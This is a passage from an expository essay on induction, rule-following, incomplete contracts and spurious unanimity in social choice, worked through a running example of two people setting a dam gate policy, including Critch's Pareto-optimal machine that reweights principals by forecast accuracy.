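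Nelson Goodman's chapter *The New Riddle of Induction* makes a puzzle out of cases like this. It starts from David Hume's observation that past events place no logical restriction on future ones. Goodman then defines "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time $t$ if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first emerald examined after $t$ would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

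The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains that the natural reply that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be defined like "grue", but with blue and green exchanged. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention $t$ to define "green": a thing is green if people examine it before $t$ and it is grue, or if they don't and it is bleen.

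The gauge has the same symmetry. Someone who describes the river by its depth has to mention the date to define "reads at least 140", because this meant at least 2.8 metres deep before the gauge was moved and means at least 2.4 metres now. Someone who describes the river by the gauge's readings likewise has to mention the date to define "at least 2.8 metres deep".

Ana and Ben would both choose to follow the depth, because flooding depends on the depth of the water, not on the gauge reading. They would agree because they share an idea of how a gauge works. But if they need that idea to know how their policy continues, writing the policy in terms of readings hasn't removed the need for a model.

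Goodman's solution was that people should project words with a better record of past use. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and people should prefer its hypothesis. This rule excludes "grue", but it can't settle the dispute about floods if Ana's family has forecast floods from 140 for generations and Ben's family has done the same from 160. In such a tie, where two conflicting hypotheses have equal support and neither uses better entrenched words, Goodman counts neither as fit for projection.

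Goodman's puzzle is about which word to use, "grue" or "green", when everyone knows what both mean. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how a person's past use of a word or rule could fix its meaning at all. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. Past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that this is how the series went before. The teacher can't refute the pupil with the earlier examples, because they fit both ways of continuing. An explicit rule such as "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" would also need an interpretation.

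Suppose Ana and Ben have classified a hundred past storms together, all with gauge readings below 140 or above 160. When the gauge first reads 150, each can claim to be using "flood" as they always have. They could add a definition, such as "ground that can't absorb any more water", but might then disagree about whether ground that absorbs a few drops an hour meets it.

Wittgenstein thought that following a rule is a practice, which people learn through training and share without interpreting the rule each time. Saul Kripke later argued that no fact about an individual settles what that person meant by a rule, and that we can speak of correct use only where a community agrees in its responses. On either account, Ana and Ben might classify floods alike without sharing a theory of the valley if they learned the job from the same dam keeper. But that training would cover only familiar rivers,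 and their models may lead them to classify floods differently in conditions their teacher never showed them.

### What people see when they look at the river

On the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's view, Ana and Ben might observe different things even if they put the gauge aside and looked at the river. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagined Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Kepler thinks the earth turns, while Tycho thinks the sun moves around it. Hanson held that, in an important sense, they don't see the same thing, although their eyes receive the same light. Philosophers call this the theory-ladenness of observation.

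Thomas Kuhn supported a similar view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) with an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They briefly showed people a mix of ordinary playing cards and odd ones, such as a red six of spades. Most people identified the odd cards as ordinary ones without noticing anything wrong. Kuhn thought expectations could likewise shape what scientists see.

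Jerry Fodor replied in 1984 that perception is largely insulated from belief. His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see one as longer. If beliefs freely affected perception, this knowledge ought to remove the illusion. He concluded that scientists with rival theories can share observations, because most of their theories don't affect what they see. Paul Churchland objected that long training can change perception, as when people who wear inverting lenses for days or weeks learn to get around in them.

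Fodor's argument supports some of the shared observations Ana and Ben need. They will both see brown water reach the third step of the bridge and read the same number on a display, whatever they think about springs. But they may not both see a flood, because that judgement depends on what else they believe about the water, and Fodor didn't claim otherwise.

The gauge's reading depends even less on Ana's and Ben's opinions, but its design depends on a theory. One common type measures water pressure and converts it into a depth by assuming a fixed density. If silt makes the river 5% denser than the designer assumed, the gauge will show a depth of 2.8 metres as 2.94 metres, or 147 instead of 140. Ben, who watches for silt, may want to correct the reading, while Ana may never have thought that silt could affect it.

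### How a longer list changes belief in a flood

The conditions in a plan can also affect how likely people think those conditions are. In Jeffrey's decision theory, splitting an event into parts leaves a person's valuation alone unless it changes their probabilities. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, developed a theory of people whose probabilities do change. They treat each description of the possibilities as a list of events $E_1,\dots,E_n$. The person gives each event a weight $\nu(E)$ and believes in a listed event to the degree

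$$\mu(E_i)=\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\nu(E_1)+\dots+\nu(E_n)}.$$

Suppose Ben reads a list with two items, "flood" and "no flood", and gives each a weight of 2. His probability for a flood is 2/4 = 0.5. Then someone replaces "flood" with "flood from rain" and "flood from melting snow", each with a weight of 1.5. His probability for a flood of either kind is now 3/5 = 0.6, although the list still covers the same events.

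This could change his vote, even though the program would do the same thing with either list. Suppose that keeping the gate shut all week is worth 4 to him if there is a flood and −5 if there isn't, and that leaving the present policy in place is worth 0. With the short list, shutting the gate is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so he votes against it. With the longer list, it is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, so he votes for it.

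The effect arises because the weight of "flood" is less than the combined weight of its parts. One way to get such weights is to mix an ordinary probability $p$ with an equal share for every item on the list:

$$\nu(E)=\alpha\,p(E)+(1-\alpha).$$

If $\alpha$ is 2/3, a flood with an ordinary probability of 1/2 gets a weight of 2/3, and each half of it gets 1/2. These are Ben's weights divided by 3. If $\alpha$ is 1, the list makes no difference. If $\alpha$ is 0, every item is equally likely. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert made this kind of mistake when he listed the results of two coin tosses as heads on the first toss, heads on the second only, and no heads. He gave each a probability of 1/3 and concluded that the chance of at least one head was 2/3, when it is 3/4.

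Ahn and Ergin base their theory on psychological experiments. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that car mechanics' estimates of why a car wouldn't start depended on whether a list named the parts of each component. Such effects seem to be stronger when people know less. Fox and Clemen asked business students at Duke University to estimate the salaries of recent graduates. How the researchers divided the salary ranges greatly affected estimates for Harvard's law graduates, but had much less effect on those for Duke's own business graduates. Reminders of overlooked possibilities explain some of these effects, but they can't explain all of them. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's estimates of how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the week depended on whether the other six days appeared separately, even though people already knew what those days were.

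Given any one list, people in this theory have ordinary probabilities and maximize expected utility. If Ana and Ben read the same list before voting, each can be consistent, and neither will notice that a different list would have led to a different vote. Ahn and Ergin assume that someone who compares two lists uses every distinction found in either list. Ana and Ben would then consider the same set of events after reading both drafts of a plan.

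This works because every list in the theory divides up a single set of states. If Ana's draft contains "flood with a strong spring" and "flood with a weak spring", Ben can read the words, but his model has no states for them to divide. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) uses "ontology" for the states and outcomes a person has in mind, and lets it change with circumstances. But he too builds each person's states by grouping objective ones, which he describes from the viewpoint of an omniscient observer. Ana and Ben have no such observer to give them the full set of states.

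### Conditions that nobody listed

Dietrich distinguishes two ways a set of states can be inadequate. The states can be too coarse, as when a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island considers a tsunami but not the direction it comes from. They can also leave something out, as when the planner doesn't think of tsunamis at all.

Conditional plans make the second failure hard to notice. "If the river is in flood, send 0; otherwise send 7" appears to cover everything, because "otherwise" includes every case except a flood. If an earthquake cracks the dam, the program will send 7, though neither Ana nor Ben considered what it should do in that case. The list of readings also appears to cover everything, because it contains a digit for every reading, whatever caused it.

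Failing to think of something differs from giving it a probability of zero. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, point out that an apparently empty remark, such as "the dam might or might not crack", can change the decision of someone who hadn't thought of a crack, but not that of someone who had considered one and ruled it out. They explain that standard theories have trouble with this difference because they use one set of states for both the ways the world could be and the possibilities the person has in mind. The person therefore can't overlook anything the theorist has included.

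Dietrich proposes that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old events should keep their proportions. Ben, for example, gave 0.2 to a flood and 0.8 to normal conditions before he considered that the dam might crack. The rule doesn't determine what probability he should give the crack, but if he gives it 0.1, he should lower the other two to 0.18 and 0.72.

Even someone who foresaw every possibility might not be able to describe them all in writing. In 1964, the American judge Potter Stewart admitted that he might never succeed in defining hard-core pornography, but added, "I know it when I see it". Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Events*, use this as their model of a problem with contracts. They also give the example of academic tenure. They know of no research department in the United States that has a complete written rule for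 when to grant it, although such a rule would save a great deal of committee work and argument. A rule such as "publish a certain number of papers in top journals" is clear but misses much of what a committee looks for.

In their formal model, each state of the world has an infinite list of features, and each feature is either present or absent. A written contract can mention only finitely many features. Two people want to insure each other against an event $Z$. They know its probability, and they can recognise it when it happens. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that there can be an event for which

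$$P(Z\mid A)=P(Z)$$

for every event $A$ that a finite description can pick out and that has a positive probability. If $Z$ happens half the time, it also happens in half of the cases that fit any written description, however long. A payment that depends on the description then insures nobody, and the best contract is no contract at all.

One can construct such an event by tossing a coin for each state to decide whether it belongs to $Z$. One can also number the states and choose their features so that $Z$ consists of the odd-numbered ones. Al-Najjar and colleagues argue that "the odd-numbered states" is still not a short description of $Z$ in the parties' language, because that language has words for features but not for the numbers, and writing out the numbering would take forever. Whether a description is simple depends on the vocabulary, as it does with "grue".

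The result relies on an unusual kind of probability, based on how often an event occurs in an infinite sequence of states. *Incomplete written contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1994) used an earlier model with a continuous range of states and ordinary probabilities, and found that finite rules can usually come as close as one likes to the ideal contract. The result therefore doesn't establish that any real river is beyond description. Every set of readings on Ana and Ben's gauge has a finite description, since there are only 256. But the two people in the example share a language, a set of states and a probability for $Z$, and they still can't write their plan, so a common ontology would not guarantee Ana and Ben a complete conditional plan.

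### Agreeing on payoffs before knowing the details

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that people who can't describe what might happen can still write a contract if they can estimate how much they stand to gain or lose. They write the contract about the gains and losses, and fill in the physical details when they know them.

In the simplest example, a buyer will need a good that nobody can describe yet but that will be worth a known amount to the buyer. The contract lets the seller describe a good later. The buyer can then accept it and pay that amount, or refuse it and pay nothing. At the dam, Ana and Ben could agree that if something unexpected happens, Ana may propose a gate setting, and Ben will either accept it and pay her 100 or refuse it and pay nothing. Neither has to describe the event in advance.

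More complicated contracts need a way to make people tell the truth about what something is worth to them. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes one for a buyer and a seller who both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, though no court could check. The buyer should pay the true value. If the buyer declares 10, the seller can challenge the declaration. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 and can either buy the good for 6 or take a 50% chance of getting it free.

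If the good is really worth 14, buying it at 6 brings the buyer 8, which is more than the 7 the half chance is worth. So the buyer buys, which proves the declaration was false, and the seller collects 9 + 6 = 15. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, and would have had 0 by telling the truth. If the good is really worth 10, buying it brings the buyer 4 and the half chance brings 5. The buyer takes the half chance, and the seller pays a fine of 9 for a false challenge. So the buyer has no reason to lie, and the seller has no reason to challenge an honest declaration.

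Maskin and Tirole prove a general version of this result. It requires that both parties learn what has happened, that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible, and that the contract doesn't reward differences that don't affect anyone's preferences. Suppose a worker's product turns out blue if he worked hard and red if he didn't, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties had foreseen the colours, they could have agreed to pay him only for a blue product. If they didn't foresee them, neither party's later choices can prove his effort, so his pay has to depend on the product's quality, which is partly luck.

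The idea is attractive for Ana and Ben because payoffs are numbers. Ben can learn that a slow release is worth 50 to Ana without believing in the spring that makes it valuable to her. But the buyer and the seller each need to be sure of what the other knows. Aghion and colleagues show that honesty can break down if each has even a slightly unreliable signal of the good's value. Suppose the buyer's signal is more reliable than the seller's, and the seller expects buyers to be honest. If the seller's signal is high but the buyer declares a low value, the seller concludes that the buyer's signal was low and doesn't challenge the declaration. A buyer with a high signal can foresee this and will falsely declare a low value.

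People don't always behave as the theory predicts, even when they have perfect information. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test in which contracts meant to induce truth-telling failed to do so in a substantial number of cases where both sides knew the good's value.

Economists have also disputed whether the parties would stick to the contract. Some fines must go to an outsider, and just before paying one, both parties would do better to cancel the contract and share the money. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, used this possibility of renegotiation to defend the view that contracts are incomplete. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, answers that a random fine would work if the parties dislike risk. The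 person who made the false challenge would win or lose a large sum on a coin toss, with the other party taking the opposite side of the bet. This would punish the challenger without, on average, rewarding the other party. But Maskin concedes that it may be unrealistic to expect people to foresee their payoffs.

For the contract over payoffs to work, Ana and Ben don't need a common description of emergencies, but they do need common knowledge of each other's valuations and a court whose classification of actions they both accept. That is a lot to expect, because the value of a release to Ana depends on a pressure that she can't see and that Ben thinks doesn't exist. They could replace the true value with the amount she would be willing to pay, but they would then be contracting about her opinion of the spring. The court also needs its own way of telling actions apart in order to check which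 ones are possible.

### Naming a gauge or a judge

A simpler remedy is to keep every distinction that either of them makes between readings, as they could with options on the ballot. Ana's line at 140 and Ben's at 160 divide the readings into three groups: below 140, from 140 to 159, and 160 or more. Each group is assigned one of two digits, so there are $2^3=8$ policies. Ana's favourite sends 7, 0, 0 and Ben's sends 7, 7, 0, so they disagree only about the middle group and can bargain over that without deciding which readings are really floods. This replaces a shared ontology of floods, as long as both can express their distinctions in readings that they both accept. It wouldn't help if Ana's line depended on the pressure in the spring and two hours with the same history of readings could fall on opposite sides of it.

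They could also define a flood by an instrument, agreeing that the river is in flood whenever the gauge on the north pier reads 150 or more. This gives them one policy instead of two. They can apply it while disagreeing completely about what causes high water, since they need to share only a gauge, a number and a way to find the north pier. But they can't then object if a float stuck in the ice gives a high reading and the gate shuts on a dry day. If they guard against this by writing "an accurate gauge", they have to agree on what accuracy is, and they may disagree again about the silt in the water.

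A judge can deal with ice, silt and cracked dams that nobody listed in advance. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the river counts as in flood whenever Clara, the dam keeper, presses a button. The button gives the program a definite input, and Clara may recognise a dangerous river even if she could never define one. Ana and Ben don't need to share her concept of a flood, or even understand it. They each need to predict when she will press the button to decide how much they like the plan. If Ana expects her to press it at 140 and Ben expects her to wait until 160, at least one of them will be wrong, but they will have agreed to the same policy.

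Naming Clara therefore removes the need for a shared ontology when somebody applies the plan, although her ontology then determines what happens to the gate. Describing her as "a competent hydrologist" instead doesn't remove that need, because Ben may refuse to count anyone who believes in the spring, and Ana anyone who doesn't. A clause about what "a reasonable person" would call a flood, or a longer definition in terms of saturated ground, also moves the dispute from "flood" to another word.

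Names also stop working when the thing they refer to is gone. Clara may retire, and a large flood could carry away the gauge on the north pier just when a reading matters most. Ana and Ben could name a second gauge and keeper, and then a third, but if they want the plan to outlast every gauge and keeper they name, they will have to write down what would count as a replacement.

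## What does agreement on an action show when the parties expect different results?

If Ana and Ben make Clara the judge of floods, they can adopt the same policy even though they expect her to press the button at different levels. They could also agree to open the gate while expecting opposite results, but then at least one of them must be wrong about the valley. Their agreement determines what the program will do, but it may not show that opening the gate is a good idea.

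Suppose there may be a layer of clay under the meadow. Both their models contain clay, but nobody has drilled to check. If there is clay, opening the gate will make a wetland, because the water will stand on the clay, and shutting it will let the meadow dry out into farmland. If there is no clay, opening the gate will make farmland, because the water will sink in and leave fertile silt, and shutting it will make a wetland, because the reservoir will seep through the ground.

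| | Clay | No clay |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | Wetland | Farmland |
| Shut the gate | Farmland | Wetland |

Ana wants a wetland and is 80% sure that there is clay, while Ben wants farmland and is 80% sure that there isn't. If each values the outcome they want at 1 and the other at 0, Ana values opening the gate at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and shutting it at 0.2. Ben gets the same two values, so they both vote to open the gate, but only one of them will get the outcome they want.

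Drilling a hole would end the agreement. If clay came up, Ben would want the gate shut, and if none came up, Ana would.

### The bridge that everyone wanted

According to *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (Baccelli and Pivato, 2020), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin coined the phrase "spurious unanimity" for agreement of this kind. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, Mongin imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a richer neighbour at no cost. All its citizens want the bridge, but they expect different results. Some dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that this way of life will disappear. The others treasure it and expect the neighbour's businesses to ignore such a small country, so that the bridge will only make life a little more convenient.

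The algebra is short. Let option $a$ lead to outcome $c$ if an event $E$ happens and to $c'$ if it doesn't, and let option $b$ do the reverse. If $E^c$ stands for $E$ not happening, person $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

$$\big(P_i(E)-P_i(E^c)\big)\big(U_i(c)-U_i(c')\big)>0.$$

With clay as $E$ and a wetland as $c$, Ana's two factors are 0.6 and 1, and Ben's are −0.6 and −1. Both products are 0.6, because Ben's two disagreements with Ana cancel out. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, if two people have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree spuriously in this way on infinitely many pairs of options.

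Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin objects that an outside observer needs a reason to prefer the bridge, and that the citizens' bare preference for it isn't one. The observer therefore has to look at the citizens' own reasons, which conflict. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only by siding with one group, and then the unanimity gives no further reason to prefer it.

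Mongin extends the argument to a second version of the story, in which everybody knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, the other does the reverse, and each thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets. Mongin thinks their unanimity is no more compelling than in the first version.

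This is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken about the bridge and so nobody will be disappointed. Many ordinary compromises are like this. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* recalls Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who agree that a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan. An outsider might think the plan is bad but couldn't tell either of them that they had misunderstood what it would do, whereas someone who knew what was under the meadow could tell Ana or Ben that.

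### Combining beliefs and values

A planner might try to avoid the problem by working out what the group as a whole believes and wants. Suppose the planner gives clay a probability of $p$, gives Ana's values a share $w$ and gives Ben's the rest. A wetland is then worth $w$ and farmland $1-w$, and the advantage of opening the gate over shutting it is

$$(2p-1)(2w-1).$$

If the planner takes the midpoint between Ana's and Ben's views on both questions, so that $p$ and $w$ are both 0.5, the advantage is zero and the planner is indifferent, although Ana and Ben both want the gate open. If the planner leans towards Ana about the clay and towards Ben about the meadow, with $p=0.6$ and $w=0.4$, the advantage is −0.04, and the planner will shut the gate against both their wishes. The planner will favour opening the gate only if it leans towards the same person on both questions.

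Even that isn't enough once there are other proposals. Suppose a second scheme would turn one field into wetland if there is clay, and three fields into farmland if there isn't. Each new wetland field is worth 1 to Ana and −1 to Ben, and each new farmland field is worth −1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Ana expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and Ben expects −0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.2, so both want the scheme. A planner with $p=0.6$ who leans towards Ana's values will reject it, because by her values it is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

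Ana and Ben would both still want the scheme if the farmland came to 3.9 fields. To accept every such scheme that they both want, a planner who leans towards Ana's values needs to give clay a probability of at least 0.8. A planner whose probability lies between Ana's and Ben's would therefore have to use Ana's probability exactly.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, and Mongin proved one for Savage's theory in 1995. Mongin's theorem assumes that a group's members have sufficiently different probabilities and utilities, and that they and the observer all obey Savage's axioms. If the observer always follows the members' unanimous strict preferences, the observer's probabilities or utilities must be those of a single member, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. A stronger requirement is that the observer be indifferent whenever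 all members are, and prefer one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the other. No observer can meet it. Differing beliefs cause the conflict. When everyone accepts the same probabilities, the observer can respect unanimity by adding up the members' utilities, as John Harsanyi showed in 1955.

According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up the Pareto principle than let the observer depart from Savage's axioms. But few give it up completely, because it seems harmless when people agree about the facts.

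### Which agreements should count?

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both are at least 85% sure of winning. Under the unrestricted Pareto principle, society would have to prefer the duel too.

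Their repair restricts the principle to options for which everyone gives the same probability to each outcome. When everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that the restricted principle holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. It allows the planner who splits the difference between Ana and Ben to be indifferent about the gate, because Ana and Ben disagree about what opening it will do.

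The restriction also excludes some agreements that look harmless. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives an example in which Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks it has a 30% chance. If he provides the $1 million in return for half the profit, he expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $800,000. Their beliefs are very different, but the deal doesn't depend on the difference, since it would suit both of them if they agreed on any probability of success above 1/6.

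A proposal therefore passes their 2014 test only if there is a single belief under which everyone involved would still prefer it. Opening the gate fails because Ana would need clay to be more likely than not and Ben would need the opposite. Applying the test requires knowing what the parties want, but not what they believe. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't have a single probability for each event.

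The test can also be too permissive. *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) shows this with a bet about the stuffing of a $90 pillow. Alice and Bob agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, in which case they will resell the pillow for $150 and gain $30 each. Alice pays for the pillow and gives Bob $10 if it contains ordinary feathers, and Bob pays for it and gives Alice $10 if it contains polyester. Each thinks there is a 10% chance of being the one who pays, so each expects to gain 0.1 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = $1.

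Both parties would still want the bet if they thought goose down had a 70% chance, feathers 20% and polyester 10%, so the bet passes the 2014 test. But both actually give goose down only a 10% chance. Qu requires the hypothetical shared belief to keep every probability on which the parties already agree. With goose down fixed at 10%, no shared belief makes the bet attractive to both.

Levi's proposal, as Metschl explains it, is stricter. Each person keeps their own values and evaluates the options using each person's probabilities in turn. The agreement counts only if nobody's preference reverses under any of them.

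| Test | Opening the gate | The company | The pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the outcomes the same probabilities | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Some shared belief would support the agreement | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Such a belief exists and keeps the agreed probabilities | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Each party's actual belief would support it | Fails | Passes | Fails |

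People can also agree spuriously when their beliefs are the same. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a country that can install a defence against predators that will wipe out its fish if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more. With less warming, the defence would reduce the catch. The firms that make the defence expect only 2 degrees of warming but want the contract. The fishing industry expects at least 4 degrees and wants protection.

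Suppose instead that both industries think the warming could be anywhere from 2 to 4 degrees, and that the fishing industry judges each option by its worst case. It will still support the defence, but only as insurance. If a treaty gave its boats access to a neighbour's safe waters, the fishing industry would withdraw its support without changing its beliefs about the sea.

Danan and colleagues therefore count a preference only if it holds at every probability a person considers plausible. They also consider a further restriction, which counts only agreements about options whose outcomes everyone values alike. The same four economists published related results in *Robust Social Decisions* (2016). According to the summary of that article in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), a society that respects all such shared preferences can give weight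 to everyone's tastes only if at least one set of probabilities is plausible to everyone. With the further restriction, it can give weight to everyone's tastes even if no set is plausible to everyone.

Kurata and Nakamura study shared hesitation. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. They both think the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in state A, and these values are swapped in state B. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform's expected value to Ann is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 if the probability of state A is 0.8, and its expected value to Bob is also 10 if that probability is 0.2.

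If society had to respect this shared refusal, it couldn't say the status quo was at least as good. Yet the average of the two utilities under the reform is −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a general rule of this kind usually forces society to ignore all but one person's tastes, even when everybody considers the same probabilities plausible. They also avoid the problem by applying the rule only to options on which tastes agree. Since Ana and Ben want opposite things for the meadow, neither common-taste rule would help a planner decide about the gate.

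### When agreement about a probability misleads

Most of these repairs treat agreement about probabilities as safe. Mongin has a counterexample that works for any urn holding mostly black balls. Suppose the urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

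Before anyone draws, the probability of an even number is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Someone who draws a white ball lowers it to 0.1, since the number is then even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who draws a black ball raises it to 0.9. If both people report that an even number is unlikely, both must have drawn white, so the observer should be certain that the number is even.

The two people would have changed their minds if they had heard each other's answers, so a rule that requires the observer to follow them whenever they agree on both probabilities and values would give the wrong result here. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the 2004 repair, which can require society to act against what everyone would prefer if they pooled their private information. Before Ana and Ben treat an agreement as evidence about the valley, they should at least tell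 each other what they have measured.

### Why respect the agreement anyway?

Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements is a well-known defence of agreeing without shared reasons. People who settle a case this way show each other respect, because nobody has to give up a basic conviction. In one of his examples, people agree to protect an endangered species, some because they feel a duty to nature and others because the species might provide medicines.

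But all these people expect the species to survive. Like the Catholic and the communist, they want the same plan for different reasons and know what it contains. Ana and Ben expect different results for the meadow, so Sunstein's examples support their agreement much less directly.

A stronger defence is that the decision is the parties' to make. Metschl points out that people may insist on their unanimous choice even when they know it comes from radically different beliefs, and may see no reason to evaluate it with beliefs they are sure are false. Mongin's argument leaves room for this, because it separates the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that what citizens decide together is legitimate. A candidate everyone votes for has won the election even if some people voted tactically. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues argue in their 2004 article only that the gentlemen's agreement can't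 justify the duel to society, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

If Ana and Ben own the meadow, they may be entitled to open the gate. But a neighbour who will also have to live with the result can't tell just from their votes to open it whether to expect a wetland or farmland.

Opening the gate is also a bet, which Ana wins if there is clay and Ben wins if there isn't. Adults often make bets, and Ana and Ben have both accepted the risk of losing. Each expects to be better off by 0.6 than with the gate shut. But opening it can't make them better off in total, because exactly one of them will get the meadow they want either way. Gilboa and colleagues compare a bet on the price of oil with a trade in which one person swaps bananas for another's apples. The two have the same mathematical form, but someone who prefers apples can't be wrong about that, while at least one of two people with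 different probabilities for the oil price must be.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Critch and Russell's cake-sharing robot is designed to carry out bets like this by giving the whole cake to whoever predicted its colour. Long before the robot decides, Alice and Bob have each accepted that they may get nothing. Critch works out how a machine with a Pareto-optimal policy must behave over time.

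The machine starts with a weight for each person. At each step it chooses the action with the highest weighted total of expected utilities, and it calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs. When an observation $o$ comes in, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that the person had given to $o$, allowing for the machine's own actions. If the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, person $j$'s new weight is

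$$\frac{w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o)}{w^1\,\mathbb{P}^1(o)+w^2\,\mathbb{P}^2(o)}.$$

Suppose the program opens the gate and water stands on the meadow. Ana had given this outcome a probability of 0.8, and Ben had given it 0.2. If they started with equal weights, Ana's weight is now 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and Ben's is 0.2.

The change in weights also affects later decisions unrelated to clay. Suppose the program must choose between a setting worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and another worth 3 to Ben and nothing to Ana. With equal weights it would have chosen Ben's setting, by 1.5 to 0.5, but with weights of 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben it chooses Ana's, by 0.8 to 0.6.

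The formula is the same as the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis, but here it also determines how much each person's wishes count. Critch admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive. Being right about clay doesn't make Ana's wishes about the meadow any more important. But Ana and Ben each expect to gain from the arrangement, because each expects to be the better forecaster. If they kept the weights fixed, they would turn down a bet they both want. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the program would follow Harsanyi's rule of adding up utilities.

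The program also avoids the planner's difficulty. Critch proves that it acts as if a single coin toss had decided both whose model is true and whose values are correct. With a fair coin, the gate looks like this:

| Result of the toss | Value of opening | Value of shutting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's model and Ana's values | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben's model and Ben's values | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The program therefore opens the gate, as both of them want, whereas the planner who averaged beliefs and values separately was indifferent. Mongin's theorem doesn't rule out this result, because it assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state is true. Critch notes that many people would call it a mistake to mix questions of fact and value this way, and describes the coin as a fiction that makes the mathematics work.

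Under an agreement of this kind, if Ben gives a reading zero probability and it occurs, his weight falls to zero and no later observation can restore it. He accepted this when he was certain that the reading would never occur, but he may want to renegotiate once it has.

Critch's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If Ben has measurements that Ana hasn't seen, she might benefit from trading some of her weight for them. People may misstate their beliefs to get a better deal. And the result doesn't determine the starting weights. A program that ignores Ben can satisfy Critch's condition, since any change that helped him might leave Ana worse off.

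### When the parties have no events in common

The clay was a convenient example because both models contain it. Suppose instead that what matters is whether the spring is strong. Ana is 80% sure that it is, and predicts a wetland if the gate opens. Ben predicts farmland because he thinks the soil will drain. The economists' models described above, from Mongin's to Kurata and Nakamura's, give everyone the same set of states, so what follows is an inference from their definitions, not a result stated in that work.

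A repair that requires shared beliefs about an event can't be applied if one party's model has no counterpart of that event. The 2004 condition depends on whether Ana and Ben give the strong spring the same probability, and the 2014 test depends on what they would prefer if they did. Ben's model has no counterpart of the strong spring, so he gives it no probability, not even zero.

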